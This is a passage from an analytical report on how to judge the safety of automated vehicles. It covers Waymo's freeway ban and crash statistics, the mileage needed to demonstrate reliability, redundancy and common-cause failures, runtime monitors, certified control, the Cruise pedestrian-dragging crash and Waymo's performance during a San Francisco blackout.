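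Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three cars that had entered an active construction zone near Burlingame "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", and one that had tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic on another freeway. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame entry to 5 November, so it was probably not the one on 9 November. Before the cars may return, Waymo must provide evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

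Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. The remedy is to stay off freeways until a permanent fix is ready. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that freeway testing will continue with a specialist in the car.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these 24 entries, or tell whether the June update made them less frequent, without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. But in ISO 21448's terms, closed lanes remained a known hazard after two updates meant to make them safe. NHTSA is investigating whether an update for stopped school buses failed in a similar way. The clusters of five and seven entries in a day also suggest that cars running the same software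 make the same mistakes, so several can fail at the same rare closure before anyone reacts.

### Is the safety claim circular?

The claim that a system is "safe within its domain" may mean very little if developers can define the domain as whatever conditions their system handles. After any crash, they could say the conditions were outside the domain. In the extreme case, the domain is "all conditions in which the car drives safely", and no evidence could count against the claim.

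The safety claim is meaningful if developers describe the conditions in measurable terms before testing, without referring to the system's performance. If they set a limit of 10 mm of rain an hour and the shuttle hits someone in 8 mm an hour, they cannot say that the rain was too heavy. Developers can then honestly claim safety for a narrow domain. Guidance from the University of York recommends further restrictions when developers cannot demonstrate enough safety in the conditions they first chose. It also calls for evidence that the vehicle detects when those conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, so the safety claim must cover departures from the domain too.

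The objection has more force when a developer redraws the boundary after an incident. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a fix for flooded lanes, as NHTSA noted in its reply to the recall. It stopped driving on freeways altogether in response to problems with closed lanes. Both restrictions protect people immediately and are better than operating without them. But a regulator who looks only at the current domain will see a system whose known problems all lie outside that domain. The history of the boundary better shows how well the developer understood the system when it first went into service.

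### Leaving the domain without noticing

Excluding a difficult condition from the operational design domain reduces what a car must do in that condition, but the exclusion protects people only if the car can detect the condition. For example, Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives a sample domain for a feature that drives only on well-maintained freeways that are not under construction. To stay within that domain, a car has to recognise construction, which Waymo's cars sometimes failed to do. ISO 34503 does not help with this, because its scope excludes requirements for monitoring the domain's attributes.

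A car can check some limits without recognising anything. It can get the time from a clock, the road from a map, and reports of heavy rain from a weather service. Planned roadworks can also go on the map, and Waymo's June remedy included better ways to identify them in advance. All six Phoenix entries were into planned zones, so a complete and current list might have prevented them. It would not have helped in an emergency such as the fire that Zoox's car drove into.

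For unplanned changes, developers can add runtime monitors, which check during operation whether other components can still be trusted. They can also program the car to respond to a possible change, as Waymo did when it slowed cars that might be in a construction zone. Both measures need some sign that conditions have changed. The Thai system had an easier task, because a dark or blurred photograph is visibly defective and a nurse can take another. A car may misread the cones in a closed lane even when the camera's picture is sharp and well lit.

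Testers can deliberately drive a car outside its domain to measure how often it notices. ASAM lists this among the uses of a written domain, since test designers can build scenarios around its limits to see whether the fallback works. These tests weaken the second objection for rain, darkness and roadworks, but they can't settle it for conditions nobody thought to include.

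## Reliability and how much evidence it takes

Even inside its operational domain, a shuttle will sometimes fail, and the official who approves it needs to know how often. Reliability is the probability of operating without failure over a given distance or time, so a figure such as 99.9% means little by itself. A shuttle that is 99.9% reliable per mile fails about once every 1,000 miles, while one that is 99.9% reliable per year of service fails about once every 1,000 years. Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes more driving.

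### The exposure formula

Suppose that every mile carries the same probability p of a death and that no mile affects another. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn)

To show that a car's rate is below p, testers can drive until a car with a rate of exactly p would have had only a 5% chance of getting that far. Setting exp(−pn) to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

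In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this formula to American road deaths. The 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives n = 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A car more dangerous than the average driver would fail this test at least 95% of the time, but that doesn't mean a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. The 95% level is a convention. A 50% level, which Kalra and Paddock say carmakers sometimes use for components, would require 64 million miles, and a 99% level would require 422 million.

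If somebody dies during the test, the testers have to drive until a rate of p would have produced no more than one death only 5% of the time:

exp(−pn) × (1 + pn) = 0.05

The solution is pn = 4.74, which gives n = 435 million miles. A second death raises the distance to 578 million. These distances show only that the car is no worse than average. To measure its death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate and more if the car is safer.

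A robotaxi company can show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers on injuries long before it can show the same for deaths. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

Neither assumption behind the formula is quite true. The probability p stays constant only if the car and its surroundings do, and after every software update it is less clear how much of the old record still applies. Miles aren't fully independent either, because cars running the same software can all make the same mistake in a rare situation, as Waymo's clusters of lane-closure incidents suggested.

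### One in a billion per hour

Aviation authorities expect catastrophic airliner failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 10,000 copies of the system running at once, it would still take 34 years. The American road death rate that Lala used comes to 550 deaths per billion hours of driving, so the target for cars is far less strict.

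Two papers in 1993 argued that clever testing could not overcome this limit for software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examined the shortcuts engineers had hoped to use. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. But the last few bugs may each show up only once in many millions of hours, and waiting for them takes about as long as testing the finished program directly. Another was to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure probabilities. Multiplying them is valid only if the programs fail independently, and checking this would require observing joint failures, which are as rare as failures of the whole system.

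Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead a reasonable person to expect. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate (every rate equally likely) and sees t hours without a failure, then

probability of another s hours without failure = t ÷ (t + s)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, but only about one chance in a million of lasting a billion. To expect much more than the record shows, an observer must already have had strong reasons to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini considered the usual reasons, including a careful development process, experience with similar systems and mathematical proof, and judged that none could support a figure like one failure in a billion hours. They argued that software might well be that reliable,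 but nobody could establish it in advance.

Learned components make this worse. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), learned components rule out most of the established ways of gaining confidence in a system before it goes into use. The driving record therefore matters more. Strigini, a co-author of the paper, still thought in 2025 that RAND's conclusion was right if the record is the only evidence, according to a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A developer usually has other evidence too, but it is hard to decide how much it should count.

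### Letting earlier evidence count

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as test results come in. When tests produce few or no failures, the starting probabilities largely determine the result, and nobody can justify them in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The method is then used to calculate the least favourable result that any set of starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs could give.

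In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, so that its death rate is at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. The assessor wants to become 95% confident that the car is no worse than human drivers, whose rate is p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If no one dies, the least favourable possibility is that a good car is exactly 100 times safer and a bad one only just worse than a person, because those two are the hardest to tell apart. The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. After n miles without a death they have grown by a factor of exp((p − ε)n), so

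n = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (p − ε) = 69 million miles

A good car would cover that distance without a death 99% of the time and a bad one 47% of the time, so a drive without a death roughly doubles the odds that the car is good. If the assessor starts only 10% confident, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1. That takes 476 million miles without a death, well over RAND's 275 million.

The table shows how the distance needed changes with the number of deaths. The right-hand column gives the results of Zhao and colleagues' theorem for the assessor with 90% prior confidence.

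| Deaths during the test | Miles needed from the record alone | Miles needed with 90% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 69 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.56 billion |
| 2 | 578 million | 3.04 billion |

This reversal, in which the assessor who starts with more evidence ends up needing several times as much driving, comes from the vagueness of "at least 100 times safer". That belief allows for a nearly perfect car, and Zhao and colleagues set the best possible rate at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never have killed anyone. Once a death has occurred, the least favourable assumption is that every good car would have been this safe, so the death counts very heavily against the car being good. If the assessor could show that a good car would be about 100 times safer and not vastly better, one death would raise the requirement to only 496 million miles, so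 most of the increase to 1.56 billion comes from not ruling out a nearly perfect car.

The saving of 206 million miles is only as sound as the 90% confidence, before any road testing, that the car is 100 times safer than people. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that has no learned components and stops the car when the main software fails. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional means. A sensible assessor would also ask how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be as safe as expected. There are few similar systems for robotaxis, and 90% confidence is a lot to claim before testing the car on the road.

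Confidence gained in one city carries over only partly to another. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles in one city without a death. If the assessor is 99% sure that the car will be no more dangerous in a second city, the car needs to drive about 19 million more miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the car needs to drive about 170 million.

### Waymo's first 271 million miles

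For years, RAND's figure seemed unattainable. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would need about 20 years without a death to match the average American driver. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that the company drives more than 4 million miles a week, enough to cover Koopman's 300 million in under a year and a half. But Waymo drove most of this distance with paying passengers. Kalra and Paddock asked how to show that a car is safe before the public uses it, and a record built up in service can't do that.

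Waymo's latest crash figures, published on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The benchmark is the number of crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the benchmark as exact.

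| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

All three reductions are much too large to be luck, but they are only meaningful if the benchmark is fair. Waymo builds it from police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injuries because the police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be smaller but still about 74%.

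The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and incidents too small for an ordinary driver to report to the police, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The check is only partly independent, because the crash reports and the mileage both came from Waymo. Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS warned that the federal reporting system was too weak to monitor a large expansion, since other companies do not have to publish their mileage.

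Critics have also objected to the benchmark itself. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) quotes Henry Liu, director of the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, who objects that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on faster roads. Using local human crash records that exclude freeways answers much of this objection, though Waymo can't yet adjust for time of day, and human crash rates are higher late at night. Koopman points out in the same article that around half of Waymo's miles in California are driven empty. That must lower the injury figures somewhat, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. It can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

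Zipper also reports Missy Cummings's objection that remote staff help the cars in difficult situations, and that the public doesn't know how often. The record therefore describes the cars together with their remote helpers, so a company with fewer or less skilled helpers could not assume the same result. The record also doesn't measure perception separately, since good brakes and cautious driving prevent crashes too.

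Choosing which human drivers to compare with is harder. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, and many of them drive old cars. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90% lower than those for recent human-driven models and 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The record supports the claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the existing mix of drivers on city streets in these five areas. It does not show how they compare with careful drivers, or how they perform on freeways or in snow.

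### Deaths, and three crashes in New York's argument

Two of the three serious crashes were fatal. In January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit the line of cars. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that the impact killed a person in another car, which then bumped the Waymo. The other death followed a crash in Tempe. City Journal reports that a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and that another vehicle then struck him. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, happened after the period the data cover and outside the five areas. *Man dies after being hit by car* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane.

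Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271 million miles give a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7. Its true rate could therefore be a tenth of the national rate of 1.09 or more than double it. By the exposure formula, Waymo would need to reach 578 million miles without a third fatal crash to show that it is no worse than the national average. The national figure is also a poor comparison because it includes fast rural roads, which makes a city taxi service look safer, and counts a death once even when several vehicles were involved, which makes Waymo look worse.

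Death rates based on only a few crashes can mislead in either direction. In January 2026, Zipper reports, the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman divided Waymo's 127 million miles by its two fatal crashes and got a higher death rate than the American average of about one per 80 million miles. By June, Waymo had driven farther with no more fatal crashes, and the same division gave one per 136 million miles, which is better than average. Waymo accepts that it doesn't have enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman now estimates that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. A large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but the data don't yet show that Waymo is saving lives.

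If both fatal crashes are excluded because Waymo caused neither, the human benchmark should also exclude drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. That lowers the benchmark and raises the number of miles needed.

In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared just these three Waymo crashes with 16 by New York's taxis and ride-hail cars, and reported that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times as high. City Journal, in an opinion piece favourable to robotaxis, pointed out that the two confidence intervals overlapped (0.003 to 0.040 per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for New York). It also found signs that the two groups' injuries had been counted differently. Of the 16 crashes with death or serious injury recorded for the city's professional drivers, 15 involved a death, which would mean that only one caused serious injury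 without killing anyone.

The researchers have since retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). Open Plans now calls Waymo's record "encouraging" on the web page for *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* and still asks for a comparison with professional drivers. That request is reasonable because those are the drivers robotaxis replace. Waymo says no public data exist to make the comparison properly.

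### Redundancy and shared causes

If testing can't demonstrate a very low failure rate directly, engineers can try to build one from parts that are easier to test. Redundancy means giving a system more than one way to do a job, so that it still works when one of them fails. Suppose a car looks for pedestrians with two separate channels, a camera and a lidar, and brakes if either reports a person. Each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person with probability

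1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Multiplying the two channels' miss rates is tempting because it saves so much testing. About 30,000 encounters without a miss are enough to show a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for each channel, whereas showing a rate of 1 in 100 million directly for the pair takes 300 million.

But suppose that 1% of each channel's misses come from something that blinds both at once, such as thick fog or a failed power supply. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The probability that both channels miss is then

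0.01 × 1/10,000 + (0.99 × 1/10,000)² ≈ 1 in a million

The shared 1% makes joint misses about a hundred times more common, and from there on it sets the limit.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| none | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |

If the share stays at 1%, making each channel ten times better cuts joint misses by a factor of ten, not a hundred. A third channel blinded by the same fog adds almost nothing. This kind of redundancy also causes more false alarms, because the car brakes when either channel makes a false detection.

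In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million inputs. Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 in a million. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs. The programmers had made errors on the same difficult cases, though sometimes the errors themselves were different.

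Redundancy still helped a good deal. Two versions picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, so a pair was about 50 times less likely to fail than a single program. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been less than one in a million, so an engineer who multiplied the two failure rates would have badly overstated the pair's reliability.

Learned models have much the same weakness. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann compared the pictures that different image classifiers got wrong. Networks with quite different designs failed on the same pictures far more often than chance would explain. Buying a second detector from another supplier may therefore add less protection than it seems to, particularly if both companies trained on similar data. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2022), Raphael Gontijo-Lopes,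 Yann Dauphin and Ekin Cubuk found that the more two models' training differed, the less their errors overlapped. Both studies used still photographs, so neither provides a share of common-cause failures that a carmaker could put into the table.

In a car, sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a radar, probably fail more independently than two networks reading the same camera. But a parked ambulance can hide a pedestrian from camera, lidar and radar, and if all three feed one planner that ignores stationary objects, the car may not respond to a stationary object that every sensor detected.

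A company with a large fleet could try to measure joint misses instead of assuming they are rare. About three million encounters would be enough to test a claimed rate of 1 in a million. But joint misses are hard to notice because the detectors don't disagree, as when all five of Vassilev and colleagues' detectors missed a stop sign. When a car's detectors all miss a person, the log shows an empty road, and nobody will know about the miss unless the car hits the person or somebody reviews the recording.

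## Resilience in situations nobody planned for

Redundancy protects a car against failures that engineers expected. Resilience matters when something happens that the specification doesn't cover, and it requires the car, or the people who run it, to notice the trouble and switch to something safer than carrying on.

### Three theories of resilience

In *Resilience*, Laprie (2007) defined resilience for computing systems as the persistence of dependability in the face of changes. These can be changes in what the system has to do, its surroundings or its technology, including foreseen ones. For example, a robotaxi shows resilience if it is as trustworthy after a planned software update as before it. In Laprie's scheme, robustness concerns only external faults.

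Hollnagel (2009), in *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, describes a resilient system as one that adjusts how it works before, during or after a disturbance so that it can continue to perform as required. Herrera (2018), in *Resilience Engineering and Indicators of Resilience*, quotes a later version of this description that covers both expected and unexpected conditions. The system can include people, so a company that keeps its cars in the depot before a storm is resilient in this sense even if the cars' software does nothing new.

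Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, distinguished resilient systems, which can stretch when events push them past their limits, from brittle ones, whose performance collapses suddenly. Every system has limited time, staff and equipment. As demand uses these up, the system approaches saturation, where it has nothing left for the next surprise. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, added that the spare capacity has to exist before the surprise comes.

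Suppose a power cut knocks out the traffic lights on the harbour shuttle's route. Under Laprie's definition, the service is resilient if passengers can still justifiably trust it. Under Hollnagel's, the operator also has to adjust, perhaps by sending staff to the junctions. Under Woods's, the main issue is how many staff the operator can spare and what happens when it has no more to send.

Resilience extends beyond the perturbations named in a robustness claim, which a tester can work through, to events nobody has listed. This invites the objection that it cannot be tested. Woods proposes measuring saturation by comparing the capacity a system has left with what it may soon need. This works well for a control room but less well for a neural network, which has no obvious equivalent of spare staff. His evidence consists mostly of case studies, from emergency rooms to space missions, so the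 theory is more useful for finding weak points than for predicting how often they will matter. Woods (2015) also found that some writers use "resilience" as a synonym for robustness, so an approving official can learn very little from the word alone.

### Scoring unfamiliar input

A runtime monitor can't compare a component's output with the right answer, because the car wouldn't need the component if that answer were already available. Monitors therefore rely on indirect signs of error, such as input that looks unlike the training data.

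The simplest sign is the network's own confidence, but this discards useful information. Suppose a classifier gives a picture raw scores of 10 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 2 for "car". The usual conversion to percentages turns that into 99.9% pedestrian. Raw scores of 3, −5 and −5 also become 99.9%, because the conversion depends only on the differences between scores. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), Weitang Liu, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues kept the overall size of the scores by calculating

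familiarity = ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

where z₁ to zₖ are the raw scores for the k classes. The first picture gets 10 and the second gets 3. Familiar pictures tend to get higher values, so a low one suggests that the network has seen little like it.

Liu and colleagues tried this on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. When they set the monitor to accept 95% of familiar pictures, it also accepted 33% of unfamiliar pictures. A monitor based on confidence accepted 51% of the unfamiliar ones.

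*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), by Jingyang Zhang, Jingkang Yang and colleagues, compares many such methods. Its main measure is the chance that a monitor ranks a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. For a network trained on ImageNet, the best method that needed no retraining scored about 96% on clearly different pictures but only 78% on objects that resembled the training classes. Scores also fell when the familiar pictures included blurred or unusually styled ones, which monitors tended to flag as unfamiliar too. Newer methods probably do better, but a car needs a monitor that can handle these two hard cases, because most of what it encounters resembles its training data and much of the rest is harmless variation.

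Other monitors run several models on the same input and measure how much they disagree. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues found that groups of separately trained networks mostly gave better warning of their own errors than the other methods tested, and that about five networks were enough. Every method's estimates got worse as the data moved further from the training set, which is when a car most needs them. Measuring disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the models make, as when all of Vassilev and colleagues' detectors missed the stop sign.

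Neither sign measures danger directly. A detector may find a pedestrian in a carnival costume without difficulty and still misread familiar traffic cones.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good monitor produces mostly false alarms if real trouble is rare. Suppose perception is degraded in 1 moment out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 99% of those moments but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal ones. In 100,000 moments, 100 are degraded and the monitor catches 99 of them. The other 99,900 are normal, and it raises an alarm in 999. The share of alarms that are right is

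99 ÷ (99 + 999) = 9%

If each moment lasts a second, an hour of driving brings about 36 seconds of false alarm and fewer than four of justified alarm. Catching more of the degraded moments hardly helps, while cutting false alarms helps a great deal:

| Degraded moments caught | False alarms in normal moments | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 50% |
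| 99% | 0.01% | 91% |

Liu and colleagues' monitor, with its threshold at 95%, would be right in about 1.3% of its alarms at this base rate.

Designers can make alarms more reliable by requiring the monitor to raise one in two successive moments. If false alarms are independent, 91% of the remaining alarms are correct. They usually aren't independent, since a reflection that causes one false alarm may keep causing them for ten seconds. Waiting for a second alarm also takes time. Outside information can help more. If a weather service reports fog and 1 moment in 10 is now degraded, 92% of the original monitor's alarms are correct.

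The response can also be milder. If 9% of alarms are real, there are about ten false alarms for each real one, so a response is worthwhile if it prevents more than ten times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false one. Easing off the accelerator may meet that condition even when emergency braking on a motorway does not. A chime does little harm at first, but drivers who hear ten needless chimes for every useful one may stop paying attention to them.

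### Tesla's visibility warnings

The largest public case about such a monitor concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. When Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded and to warn the driver. In October 2024, the US regulator began investigating whether this software works.

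NHTSA's March 2026 summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

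Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. This suggests that the other six would have happened anyway.

The file is good evidence that the monitor sometimes fails, but it can't show how often. An estimated 2.4 million vehicles have the feature, and the file contains only crashes, so it omits every occasion when a warning worked. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

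Tesla's public statements about FSD are hard to reconcile. The company says on its website that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it does not make the car autonomous. Elsewhere Tesla has claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has claimed that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla also announced in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed this technique or in which cars. Better processing may well help in moderate glare, but not with pixels already at their maximum.

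In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain these statements and its 2024 decision to turn the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. Tesla's reasons for the change aren't public, though frequent false alarms may have been one. NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and to report any resulting increase in missed detections.

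Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage at which NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall. No recall had followed by early December, so the defect is still only alleged.

### A simple controller in reserve

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, another component has to take over. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which that component is a second controller simple enough for engineers to verify. The complex controller, which may contain neural networks, stays in control as long as the simple one could still bring the system back to safety. The Boeing 777 has this kind of backup, based on the control laws of the older 747, and some fighter aircraft use a similar one to avoid flying into the ground.

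A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller only brakes, at 6 m/s². The backup needs 33 metres to stop the car. If the system checks the gap every tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over once the gap falls to about 35 metres. At any larger gap, the backup can still stop the car in time, whatever the complex controller does before the next check.

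Simplex depends on knowing the gap to the obstacle, so if perception misses the obstacle, the backup never takes over. It shifts trust from the main controller to perception, which in a car is usually the less reliable of the two.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor with its own, simpler perception system can't be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it catches real dangers) all at once. Their example is lidar in snow. A simple monitor might brake when 10% of the points ahead are too close, but a motorcycle can take up less than 10% of the view. If the limit is low enough to catch the motorcycle, snowflakes will set off the brakes. Software that can distinguish snowflakes from motorcycles would solve this, but it would make the monitor too complex to verify.

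Their alternative, certified control, makes the main system prove its case. To continue ahead, the main software selects lidar points as evidence that the lane is clear, and submits them to the monitor with the proposed action. The sensor has signed each point cryptographically, so faulty software cannot invent any. The monitor then checks that

1. every point is further away than the stopping distance,
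2. the points reach the edges of the lane on all sides, and
3. no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a fixed limit.

A laser pulse that returns from beyond the stopping distance had a clear path to that point. If such points cover the whole lane with only small gaps, any obstacle within the stopping distance must fit into a gap. The main software can use any method to discard returns from snowflakes. If it discards returns from a real obstacle by mistake, this leaves a larger gap in the coverage, and the monitor does not confirm that the lane is clear.

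Jackson and colleagues built this monitor on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti to stand in for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted the evidence from the car's software when there was confetti, and rejected it when they made the software discard the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, which they verified by hand, while the software it checked had 2,162.

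The method also handles missing data safely. In thick fog or smoke, too few distant points return, so the monitor does not let the car continue. But a long, open road may also return too few points because some pulses hit nothing, and tests with a model car on a test floor are a poor check for this problem. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it can miss a tall, very thin object that fits between the points. Stopping the car helps only if that is safer than continuing.

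### Cruise, October 2023

Driverless cars usually stop when their software is uncertain. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, one stopped but then moved again when it should have stayed still.

A human driver hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the next few seconds from the investigation reports. The pedestrian entered the driverless car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and braking at that moment would have prevented the collision. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her, and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

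The pullover was a fallback meant to reach what driving standards call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that this definition does not require the risk to be minimal. Clearing the lane makes sense after a side impact, which is how the software had classified the collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software had also got the woman's location and the car's own location wrong. These errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

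One camera recorded the Nissan hitting the woman, and another recorded her legs throughout the dragging. But the software had lost reliable track of her two seconds before the automated vehicle itself hit her and, much as in Tempe, did not use its earlier data about her. Exponent found no hardware or software fault.

A much cruder monitor ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, a front wheel spun, and the software stopped the car because it was not moving as commanded. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel monitor worked without any information about the pedestrian, which is a good argument for including some monitors that don't interpret the scene.

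Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have needed their permission to move.

Hollnagel's definition also covers recovery, which Cruise handled little better. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the company's crisis team had to work it out on its own early the next morning. A law firm's report, published by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees knew before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise planned to play a full video without pointing out the dragging, and connection problems disrupted the video in three of the meetings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

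### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waiting for confirmation had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many cars sent requests at once that replies came late, and some cars stood waiting at junctions.

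The table combines the accounts that the state regulator received from Waymo (2026) and from the city, in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters at the substation find a Waymo in the way and have to move it |
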